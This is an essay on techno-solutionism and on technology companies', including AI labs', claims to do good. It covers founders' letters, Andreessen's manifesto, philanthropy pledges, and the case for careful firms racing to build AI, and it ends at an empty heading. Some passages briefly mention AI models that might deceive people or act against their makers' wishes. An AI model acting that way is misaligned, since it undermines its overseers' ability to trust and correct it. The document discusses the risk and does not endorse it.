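# Techno-solutionism and technology companies' claims to be a force for good

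## What techno-solutionism is and where it came from

Techno-solutionism, or solutionism for short, is the belief that social problems are fundamentally technical problems that the right technology can solve. Critics use the word, and few people apply it to themselves. In the technology industry, people who hold this belief usually also claim that a company building such technology does good simply by doing business, so its size and its founders' fortunes are signs of how much it has helped. People have argued over that claim since the early years of the commercial internet.

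One of the plainest versions is in a letter to investors from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive. The letter was part of the company's February 2012 filing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Zuckerberg (2012) wrote in *Facebook IPO* that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" but to pursue a social mission, making the world more open and connected. He expected that people who shared more would understand one another better, businesses would make better products, and governments would answer more directly to their citizens. In time, new services would take on job creation, education and health care. He put money second, describing it as a way for Facebook "to build better services" and not as the reason for building them. He added that these priorities would also create the most value for shareholders in the long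 run. eWeek reported at the time that Zuckerberg owned 28 percent of the company and that the sale would leave him worth $20 billion to $25 billion.

He reasoned from a technical change, cheaper and faster communication, to social results such as more accountable officials, but spent little time on the steps between. He wrote that the voices of people online would grow in number and volume, and that they "cannot be ignored". He may have been right about some of this, but the letter does not discuss the parties, courts and legislatures that turn complaints into changed policy, or fail to.

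### What the word means

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology, gave solutionism its present meaning in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). Solutionists, in his account, recast complicated social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He borrowed the word, which he admitted was pejorative, from architecture and city planning, where people used it to mean an unhealthy taste for monumental answers to contentious questions. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, an interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, he recalled that he had been writing "silicon mentality" until he stumbled on "solutionism" during a flight, when most of the book was done.

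Techno-solutionism differs from optimism about technology. An optimist thinks that a particular tool will help with a particular problem, as the polio vaccine did with polio, while a solutionist defines the problem to fit the available tool. Morozov's example was the online course, then new and much praised, in which hundreds of thousands of students graded one another's work. Such courses deliver facts cheaply, so they seem to solve the problem if education is the delivery of facts. But if education means learning to think critically, they have replaced the original problem with an easier one. Morozov also suspected that some of the "problems" were never problems, since some inefficiency or ambiguity can be useful in politics. He still agreed that many of the solutionists' causes, including climate change and obesity, demand immediate action. Powell (2013), in *Book review*, thought he had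 not taken his critique very far, but she read him as allowing that technology can improve things once people stop assuming that it must be revolutionary.

Definitions of solutionism vary. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as the expectation that technology can solve all social problems, a view so strong that it would be hard to find anyone who holds it. In *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, Nachtwey and Seidl (2020) define solutionists as people who think that technology, in the hands of inventive business founders, is "the royal road to fixing social problems". This second definition fits Zuckerberg's letter much better. He never wrote that technology solves everything, but he wrote as if a company like his were the natural one to try to fix social problems.

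### The technological fix

The idea is older than the internet companies. Its best-known early advocate was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the federal nuclear research centre in Tennessee. He used the term "technological fix" to mean a use of technology to solve a social problem with little or no change in how people behave.

Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems arise because many people behave in ways society finds unacceptable. The usual remedy is to persuade or force each of them to change, which is slow and often fails. Technical problems require far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, setting up the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg concluded that sensible planners look for technologies that avoid the need for persuasion.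 Safer cars protect people who still drive drunk. An intrauterine device requires one decision about birth control, whereas the pill requires one every day. Cheap nuclear power could desalinate seawater, so Californians could go on watering their lawns. His largest examples were mass production, which he credited with achieving much of what Marxists had wanted a revolution to do about poverty, and the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than religious leaders had.

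His most notorious proposal was to air-condition slum dwellings to prevent riots. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found it in a letter that Weinberg sent to a White House science adviser in August 1965, two days after the end of the Watts riots. Harsh police treatment of a Black motorist had set off a week of unrest in that Los Angeles neighbourhood. Weinberg observed that riots seemed to come at the hottest time of the year. In a second letter, to the head of the riot inquiry, he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He conceded that the idea sounded "awfully pat or even cynical or frivolous". Johnston found no written reply from either man.

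In print, Weinberg was more careful than many who came after him. He called technological fixes incomplete and apt to replace one social problem with another, and he granted that "Technology will never replace social engineering". He thought they could widen reformers' options and give them more time. In a private letter of 1965, quoted by Johnston, he went further and wondered whether technology might make social science obsolete. He also noticed that a neat solution tends to draw attention to whatever problem it happens to solve, which Morozov would later turn into an accusation. Weinberg doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to prevent one. He had an interest in the matter, because he closed the essay by asking the government to set its laboratories to work on social problems, and he ran one of those laboratories.

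Weinberg wanted the government to pay for his largest projects. In 1968 he sent the presidential candidates a plan for nuclear-powered farming and industrial complexes, and argued that such projects were too expensive and too long-range for the free market to support. His argument did not involve founders' fortunes, a part of the story that comes from California.

### The counterculture and the Californian Ideology

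In *From counterculture to cyberculture*, Fred Turner (2006), a historian of Silicon Valley at Stanford, traces the change through Stewart Brand's circle of friends. Between 1967 and 1970, tens of thousands of young Americans set out to found communes. Turner calls them the New Communalists to distinguish them from others of their generation who organised political parties and marched against the Vietnam War. The New Communalists had given up on politics and looked to small-scale technology and altered consciousness for social change. Their tools ranged from axes and hoes to slide projectors and LSD. Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. In 1985 he gathered members of the same network on the WELL, an early online conferencing system, and in 1993 he and his friends helped to create *Wired*, a magazine that presented the digital world as a revolution.

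According to a popular legend, which Brand himself retold in *Time* in 1995, the hippies gave the world the personal computer. Turner finds some truth in this but thinks it leaves out the military. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory near San Francisco, where engineers invented the computer mouse, got much of its money from the Defense Department from 1963 on. Engelbart already saw his work as a way of saving the world, an outlook Turner traces to weapons research in the Second World War. Most of the communes fell apart, partly because people who had rejected politics had trouble governing themselves day to day. Brand then declared that computer engineers were the movement's true heirs. A sceptic could draw a lesson about solutionism from that sequence, but the collapse did not discourage the people who carried the idea into business. In *Don't Be Evil*, when interviewers asked where Silicon Valley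 got the notion that technology is always a force for good, Turner (2017) still named the communes.

Two critics in Britain, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), named this mixture in *The Californian Ideology*. They described a faith that joined the free spirit of the hippies to the business ambition of the yuppies, and they thought its vagueness held it together. People on the left expected computer networks to produce an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship, while people on the right expected an electronic marketplace with little government in it. Believers did not have to choose, because they expected technology to deliver both whatever anyone decided. Barbrook and Cameron's main factual charge was that believers credited entrepreneurs with achievements that had relied on public money. For its first twenty years the internet had depended almost completely on the federal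 government, American defence budgets had subsidised one generation of computers after another, and public works had supplied California's water, roads and universities.

That history holds up well. The essay is weaker as evidence of what people in the industry thought, because Barbrook and Cameron relied on *Wired* and a handful of well-known writers and did not survey anyone. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, accused them of knowing nothing about economics. They were writing a polemic. For *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) interviewed Barbrook about taking inspiration from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*.

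### From "Don't be evil" to the techlash

By 2004 Google was making the claim to prospective investors. Its *Founders' IPO Letter*, signed by Larry Page and Sergey Brin, has one section headed "Don't be evil" and another headed "Making the world a better place". In the second, the founders listed their products, including free search, free email and the two advertising systems that paid for them. They acknowledged that some people had raised privacy concerns about the advertisements in Gmail, but said they believed the service protected its users' privacy. They also said they hoped that giving such services away would help bridge the digital divide. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* calls "Don't be evil" the company's "moral compass".

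In the 2004 letter, the founders also used their wish to do good as an argument for staying in charge of Google. The company was selling the public shares with one vote each, while many existing holders kept shares with ten. Page and Brin, together with the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would control 37.6 percent of the votes, and executives and directors as a group 61.4 percent. The founders told investors that they would have little ability to influence strategy. One reason they gave was that organising the world's information is a task for a trustworthy company that cares about the public good. Google therefore had "a responsibility to the world", they argued, and the share structure would help it to meet that responsibility.

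After more than a decade of public patience, press, political and public opinion turned against the large technology companies from about 2017, a change now known as the techlash. In 2018 *The Economist* summed up the complaints as BAADD, which stands for "big, anti-competitive, addictive and destructive to democracy". Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. *The False Promise of Silicon Valley's Quest to Save the World*, published in The New Republic, recounts that Google employees asked how Dragonfly, a censored search engine planned for China, fitted a mission to make information "universally accessible". Sundar Pichai, then chief executive, answered that the mission was to serve everyone, which is a different promise. Amazon staff likewise cited the company's stated values when they objected to the sale of facial recognition to the police. Leaders could reword their mission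 statements at will, and by 2017 Facebook had dropped "open and connected" and spoke of bringing the world closer together. Employees at Google and Amazon were still able to use their companies' stated aims to argue against company decisions.

The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time, had missions from the start. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. These companies also made an argument that Page and Zuckerberg had not made to their investors: the product may be dangerous, so careful people should build it before others do.

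### What is new in the claim

Rich people have long defended their fortunes by pointing to their good works. Andrew Carnegie made his fortune in steel and gave most of it away, much of it to build public libraries. In an 1889 essay, he argued that a rich man should hold his surplus wealth in trust for the community and spend it before he died. He also believed that large-scale industry had brought comforts within reach of the poor, so the idea that business improves life is not new either. But the duty he preached began once the fortune existed, and the business that produced it did not have to be seen as charity. Corporate social responsibility, meaning what a company does for society beyond what the law requires, also keeps good works separate from the business.

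Solutionists see the business itself as the good deed. Google's founders partly kept the older habit of philanthropy, promising a foundation about 1 percent of the company's equity and profits. In 2012, Zuckerberg mentioned no gifts. Nachtwey and Seidl describe a belief that doing good leads to business success, and that business success must mean one is doing good. They compare it to the early Protestants' belief that success in business was a sign of God's favour. The second part of the belief is bolder because it treats profit as evidence of virtue. It also makes the good harder to check. An outsider can count Carnegie's libraries without looking at his steel sales, but Zuckerberg measured progress by 800 million people and 100 billion connections between them, figures that would also matter to advertisers.

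Critics of technology companies' claims to be a force for good use three terms. Legitimation means giving reasons that lead others to accept someone's wealth, power or freedom from rules as deserved. Ethics washing means displaying ethical commitments in place of binding rules or changed conduct. Moral licensing is a proposed psychological effect in which doing good, or claiming to, makes people freer to behave badly afterwards.

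Defenders and critics disagree about several separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A founder's sincerity, for example, does not determine whether a product is useful or harmful. Do the leaders of these companies believe the letters they write about their missions? Do their products bring the improvements they promise? Does thinking of oneself as a force for good lead to better or worse conduct? Do companies keep to their missions when doing so costs them money? And does the public still trust these leaders after two decades of such letters?

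## The case that profitable technology improves the world

Defenders of technology companies usually offer several arguments at once, and the arguments do not all support the same conclusion. A product's usefulness is a good reason for someone to make it. It is a weaker reason for the maker to own a hundred billion dollars, and a weaker one still for the maker to decide how everyone else will live with the product.

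### Products that people need

The simplest argument is that the product meets a need for a very large number of people. Nachtwey and Seidl point out that this is bolder than what business people used to claim. Capitalists have long appealed to something like Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which a baker who cares only about his income ends up feeding the town. But technology founders say they help people directly and on purpose. One speaker Nachtwey and Seidl quote defended an investment in driverless cars by saying that a million people a year die in cars and that traffic wastes everyone else's time. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's early work on driverless cars, said, "You are only successful if you change the lives of 1 billion people."

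This argument is strong where the facts support it. If driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, the people whose lives are saved are better off whatever the investors' motives were. But researchers have to measure such effects separately for each product, and they cannot rely on user numbers, since people can use a product heavily without gaining much from it. A founder who wants to defend the fortune as well as the product also has to show some link between the money and the good, because a product can serve an enormous public without making anyone a billionaire, as Wikipedia does through a non-profit foundation.

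### When reach and revenue grow together

In an interview that Nachtwey and Seidl quote, Justin Rosenstein, who worked on products at Google and Facebook before co-founding the software company Asana, said technology offers a significant number of chances to do good and make money at the same time. He considered Google search the biggest example of all time. In such cases, he argued, a company earns more as "the reach of the good you're doing" grows. He accepted, though, that many people do have to choose between doing good and making money. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, made the case without that qualification. He wrote that anyone who wants to become a billionaire should help a billion people, because "the world's biggest problems are the world's biggest business opportunities".

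Larry Page came to a similar view as a boy, when he read a biography of Nikola Tesla. Page later said that Tesla was one of the greatest inventors but could barely fund his own research. He thought it better to be like Thomas Edison, because an invention does not necessarily help anybody until someone produces it, gets it into the world and makes enough money to cover the cost.

Page's version is the most modest of the three and the easiest to accept. It treats profit as a means, and a company with steady revenue can keep improving a product long after a grant would have run out. It also implies a limit, since the work needs only so much money. Diamandis claimed more, and his rule works for some products and fails for others. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what AI could do for the world, gives an example of each. Amodei says mobile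 phones spread quickly in sub-Saharan Africa through the market, without needing philanthropy. But he also puts yearly output per person there at about $2,000, against about $75,000 in the United States. A company that judges a problem by what the sufferers can pay may find more opportunity in American baldness than in African malaria. Amodei does not expect the market alone to bring AI's medical benefits to the poorest countries, and he calls for philanthropy and political advocacy as well.

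Solutionists also argue in the other direction, from "we are doing well" to "we must be doing good". A simple example shows what must be true for this inference to hold. Suppose a company spends $4 to make something that a customer values at $10, and charges $6 for it. The company gains $2 and the customer gains $4, so people are $6 better off in total, and in this case the profit does indicate a benefit.

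Now suppose that making the product also does $7 of damage to people downstream of the factory, who neither bought it nor sold it. Society is $1 worse off, but the company still reports its $2 profit. Or suppose the company buys its only rival and raises the price to $9. It now earns $5 on each sale, though the product is no better, and customers who would have paid $7 or $8 go without. Addiction is harder to quantify because it casts doubt on the $10. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it has shown that they want the product, but not that they benefit from it. And when a service is free and funded by advertisers, as with Google search, users never name a price, so the revenue measures what their attention is worth to advertisers.

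Profit is decent evidence that a company does good if its market is competitive, its customers know what they are getting, and bystanders are unharmed. But a company that cites its profits as proof has to show that its own market meets these conditions, and the founders do not try to show this in the statements quoted here.

Rosenstein himself had doubts about the industry. Asana's *Do great things* (2014), his summary of a conference talk, says that technologists could fix education, end poverty, "democratize democracy" and more if they combined their powers, potentially within their lifetimes. He then complained that there were effectively two technology industries, and that the larger one appeared to care most about wealth, company valuations and advertising revenue. If making money and doing good normally went together, he would have had little to complain about, because the larger industry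 would have been doing good without meaning to. In 2014 he told technologists that they had more capacity to change the world than the kings and presidents of a century before. On the web page for that keynote, *Do Great Things*, he now calls for moving the governance of technology "into the hands of the People".

### How much of the value innovators keep

The best evidence for the defenders comes from a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, though the paper was not about the ethics of technology companies. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the social surplus from innovation. Social surplus is the total value a product creates for everyone, less what it costs to make. So if an innovation creates $100 of surplus, the innovator keeps about $2.20 and everyone else gets the rest, largely through lower prices and better goods. *What a Bargain!* (2004),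 a post on the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek, called the figure astoundingly small and raised the question of why innovators work for so little. One reason, which Nordhaus had suggested, is that they are too optimistic about what they will earn.

*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, splits the figure into two parts. Innovators capture about 7 percent of the surplus at first, and that share shrinks over the years, for example when rivals copy an idea or find a better one.

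Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who made his name with the Netscape web browser, built a moral argument on this estimate. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he rounded it to 2 percent and concluded that technological innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". (Nordhaus's figure gives about 44 to 1.) This is a better defence of profit than the argument from alignment, because the public should let somebody keep $2.20 if that is how it gets $97.80.

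But the 2.2 percent estimate is an average for American nonfarm businesses since the Second World War, so some innovators may have kept nothing and others a great deal. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries, though not for single companies. The first version of the estimate appeared in 2004, the year Google went public and Zuckerberg launched Facebook, so it includes almost no data on the businesses that people now use it to defend. A social network may keep its share of the gains for longer than a toaster manufacturer, because its users stay where their friends are.

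The $100 also doesn't subtract the harm a product does. Nordhaus worked from productivity and profits, and neither falls when a product pollutes a river, exposes someone's private life or keeps a teenager awake. The estimate doesn't show who receives the $97.80 either, and a worker who loses a job to a new machine may get very little of it.

Nordhaus's reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants to impress both investors and the public. He was partly explaining the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. He supposed that the "new economy" made up 5 percent of output and that its productivity growth jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year after 1995. This would have added about $75 billion of surplus a year at first. If the entrepreneurs could keep 90 percent of that surplus, their companies should have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. On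 the historical record they could expect to keep only 2.2 percent, so investors had priced the stocks as if the new companies would keep about forty times the usual proportion.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. If that were 2.2 percent of the surplus, the total would be about $68 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. This estimate is rough because a share price also includes an ordinary return on capital. Still, investors must expect the company either to benefit the public enormously or to keep a much larger share of the benefit than innovators usually have, which would make Andreessen's ratio less applicable.

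The estimate also weakens the argument that making money from technology shows that someone has done good. If innovators usually keep a small share of the value they create, and that share depends on how fast rivals catch up, then the size of a fortune reveals little about the size of the benefit. Innovators lose the other $97.80 to competition, and would presumably have liked to keep more of it. This is a problem for founders who offer their wealth as a sign of their character, but not for Andreessen, who writes that markets do not need people to be well intentioned.

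### Growth and progress

Andreessen's wider argument is about economic growth, which he says has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that without it people fight over what there is. He writes that, given a real problem, "we can invent technology that will solve it", and lists past examples such as the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and the internet for isolation.

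This comes close to the strongest definition of solutionism, the one that hardly anyone seemed to hold, although elsewhere in the manifesto Andreessen limits the claim to material problems. (Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has defended the word solutionism.) Andreessen is most aggressive about AI. He believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He sees no need for separate corporate good works because he thinks the business already does good, and he lists "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he regards as enemies.

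Technology is a large part of the reason most people no longer live as their ancestors did. That history is hard to dispute, and critics who write as if growth did not matter have a weak position. But it doesn't show whether a particular company does good, just as the benefits of vaccines and electric light are no evidence about a gambling app. Some of the great successes also needed more than an invention and a market. Governments and health agencies eradicated smallpox through top-down campaigns, as Amodei notes.

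Andreessen's confidence in markets rests heavily on his claim that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". He gives no evidence for it, and later in the manifesto he lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture as enemies, so he evidently thinks they occur. If they last, the public gets less than 98 percent of the value. He also denies that his philosophy is political. Meyer (2023) disputed this the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer had a point, since Andreessen takes a position on what governments should do when he attacks the precautionary principle and "statism". His firm also invests in companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

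In his essay, Amodei is at least as hopeful but reasons more carefully. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks how much difference that intelligence would make and what would limit it. Cells take time to grow, some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, clinical trials take time, and human habits are slow to change. He therefore makes different predictions for different fields.

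Amodei is most confident about biology. He thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and most of these are new tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few scientists often make several of them, and a discovery often comes years after it became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general. From this he infers that a shortage of skill limits discovery, and that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

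He is less sure about poverty. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come near China's level only at the end of that range. He is even less sure about democracy. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", and he thinks it may help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. Zuckerberg expressed no such doubt about Facebook in his 2012 letter.

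Amodei's essay gives much more reason to want AI than to admire any one company for supplying it, and he seems to recognize this. He calls it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". He also thinks AI's basic development and many of its benefits look inevitable because market forces drive them. If so, the benefits would mostly arrive without Anthropic, so the company has to justify itself by what it does about the risks.

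### The defence of the country

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska made a different case in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Palantir sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses. Like Barbrook and Cameron in 1995, Karp and Zamiska recall that the early technology industry worked closely with the American government and military. They conclude that engineers owe something to the country that made their success possible. They argue that the industry wasted much of its talent on photo-sharing, online advertising and other consumer products, and that it should help the United States and its allies build the software and AI weapons that they believe will decide future wars.

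Other defenders share part of this view. Andreessen calls a technologically strong America "a force for good in a dangerous world". Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries and uses AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. He wants democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world because he thinks AI-powered authoritarianism is "too terrible to contemplate".

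This argument, unlike the others, supports power. If a hostile dictatorship would otherwise get the decisive technology first, a democracy has good reason to want its own companies to be strong. But the argument supports the democracy's power far better than the founder's. An elected government is responsible for the country's defence, so it has a better claim to decide how its forces use a weapon than a supplier who wants the contract. The product's value also depends on what the state does with it, at home as well as abroad. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about useful products. If Karp and Zamiska are right that much of the consumer internet was a waste of talent, then having a billion users was never a good sign that a company was improving the world.

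### Giving the money away

An old defence of a fortune is that its owner will give it away. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to promise most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised more than 99 percent of his, and wrote that "my family and I will give up nothing we need or want". He added that people who put money in a collection plate give up dinners and films, whereas his shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, were "claim checks" that could do far more for others than for him. His argument for giving the money away is sound, but it does not depend on how he earned it. It would apply equally to someone who had inherited the shares or made the money by selling cigarettes.

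More than 250 people from over 30 countries have signed the Giving Pledge, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Their record is mixed, and the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2025 that the promise was mostly unfulfilled. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reports. The 32 who were still billionaires had become about 283 percent richer.

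Deceased signers are a better test than living ones, who can still keep the Pledge through their wills. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's finding that 8 of 22 deceased signers had fulfilled their pledges, which is poor, even allowing for estates that take years to settle. Another Fortune report (2025) says the institute also found that most of the giving went to private foundations and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but has no minimum amount that must be passed on each year. The Pledge's spokeswoman responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had "sparked tremendous giving" and helped to create new norms of generosity.

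Those norms look weaker now. Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge*, reports that four people signed the pledge in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, said that he had "strongly discouraged" people from signing and gently encouraged others to withdraw. He had also warned Elon Musk that Musk's money would go to left-wing non-profits chosen by Gates. Lake (2026), in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*, reports that Buffett broke with that separate pledge in June 2026. That same week, according to a Fortune headline, Musk said that MacKenzie Scott, who has given away $26 billion of her Amazon fortune, was "sadly" making the world a worse place. The wealthiest Americans still gave $22.4 billion in 2025, which was 35 percent more than the year before but less than the $38.9 billion they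 gave in 2021.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropy, and the company repeated the promise when it filed to go public in October 2026. The pledged equity was worth almost $80 billion at the last private share price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the November offering price, it was worth $112 billion. The company has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and matches employees' share pledges at up to three to one.

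The fund and the match are company commitments. The filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have no fixed dates or recipients. The value of all three depends on the share price. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated on the first day of trading that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match together could be worth about $156 billion. Canelakes redid the calculation with the closing price two trading days later and got about $144 billion. The charities that hope to benefit therefore now have a reason to want the company to prosper, whatever its products do. The giving also doesn't settle who should run the company, since a founder can give away 98 percent of his shares and keep a say in the controlling vote.

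Amodei's reason for the pledge marks a change in how technology leaders make their case. Google's founders in 2004 and Facebook's founder in 2012 told investors that growth and the public good went together. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI's profits could themselves do harm, through "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and that people whom AI makes rich have a duty to deal with its economic effects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read that essay as the darker sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's argument brings back Carnegie's view that the duty begins once the fortune exists. Andreessen has not moved in that direction. On the first day of 2026, his firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) podcast episode about the manifesto.

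It will take some time to see whether the Anthropic founders keep their word. They agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year after the November offering, though they can sell some after about six months.

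## The case that careful companies should build AI before others do

Because Amodei expects most of AI's benefits to arrive with or without Anthropic, he defends the company by pointing to AI's dangers. Frontier AI companies present themselves as a force for good while warning that their product could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged risks to humanity's survival in its share sale prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. The companies justify building AI by arguing that somebody will do so anyway, and that the world is safer if careful people do it first.

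### The argument and its premises

OpenAI made an early version of this argument in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity and would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this, but that it would still try to build AGI itself. It argued that to address AGI's impact on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

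The Charter doesn't explain why advocacy would fall short. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave reasons based on how safety research is done. Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, for example once a model is clever enough to deceive people. Some safety methods also work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic also expected that if future models were very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly said that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

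In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building it is so simple that if one company held back, others would get there "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

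The full argument has four premises. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. How safe it is depends partly on who builds it. A company can influence the outcome only by working at the frontier, and it needs a large business to pay for that. Adding another careful competitor improves safety more than it speeds up development.

The point about money is realistic. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) compares the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first big funding round in 2021 with the $30 billion it raised in a single round in February 2026. But needing money also gives a careful company the same reasons to hurry as everyone else. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, found the 2023 document unpersuasive because Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would gain from going faster. Amodei has since conceded part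 of this. He wrote in 2026 that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the danger that AI systems act against their makers' wishes.

The argument for taking a job because someone worse would otherwise do it is much older than AI. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and hears of a job at a laboratory that develops them. If George turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only results matter, George should accept, but Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught in much the same way. They can stop and let less conscientious people take their places, or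 continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

But George would fill an existing job, so the number of weapons chemists would stay the same. An engineer who joins Anthropic today is in roughly the same position. The company's founders were not, because they added a new laboratory to the existing ones.

### Safety against speed

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it faced a trade-off. It did not want its safety research to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it also did not want its safety researchers to be so cautious that they studied only outdated systems. It called this a balancing act and did not estimate the size of either risk. As an example of restraint, it reported that it had trained the first version of Claude, its AI model, in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of a public release. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly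 available models had narrowed.

An example with invented numbers shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose that without the careful company, powerful AI arrives in ten years and has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company enters, it has a 40 percent chance of building the decisive system, and that system would have only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk then falls by 2 percentage points, to 8 percent (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10).

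But a new competitor also makes the others hurry. Suppose that each year of lost time adds 1 point to the risk, because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. If powerful AI comes one year sooner, the total risk is 9 percent, and the world is still safer with the company than without it. At two years the benefit is gone, and at three the total is 11 percent, so the company has made things worse.

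In general, entering the race lowers the risk when

p × (R − r) > c × T

where p is the chance that the careful company builds the decisive system, R is the risk if a rival builds it, r is the risk if the careful company does, T is the number of years by which its entry speeds things up, and c is the risk that each lost year adds. (Someone who agrees with Andreessen that slower AI costs lives would also count each year gained as a benefit, which makes entry look better.)

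The other assumptions matter as much as the speed-up. If rivals copy enough of the careful company's methods to lower their own risk from 10 to 8 percent, the total is 9.8 percent even with a three-year speed-up, slightly lower than if the company had never existed. If the race instead leads the careful company to take less care, raising its own risk from 5 to 8 percent, and rivals copy none of its methods, a one-year speed-up is enough to raise the total to 10.2 percent, higher than if the company had never existed.

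Nobody has measured these quantities. Amodei's "nearly as fast" implies that T is small. Critics on AI safety researchers' forums think it is large, and some of them call Anthropic's founders accelerationists. They include the founders' earlier work at OpenAI in T. Anthropic itself says that several of its founders worked out the scaling laws in 2019, which showed that AI improves predictably with more data and computing power. It also says that the same team led the training of GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The critics argue that this work showed other developers how to make progress. They say Google and investors in China hesitated to put serious money into such models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

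Defenders can reply that the idea of scaling was simple enough for others to find, and that Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses. They can also object that the founders' years at OpenAI are irrelevant to whether Anthropic should exist now, since closing the company would not undo GPT-3. It is still reasonable to consider those years when judging how well the founders estimate their own effect on the race.

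### A new competitor for each distrust

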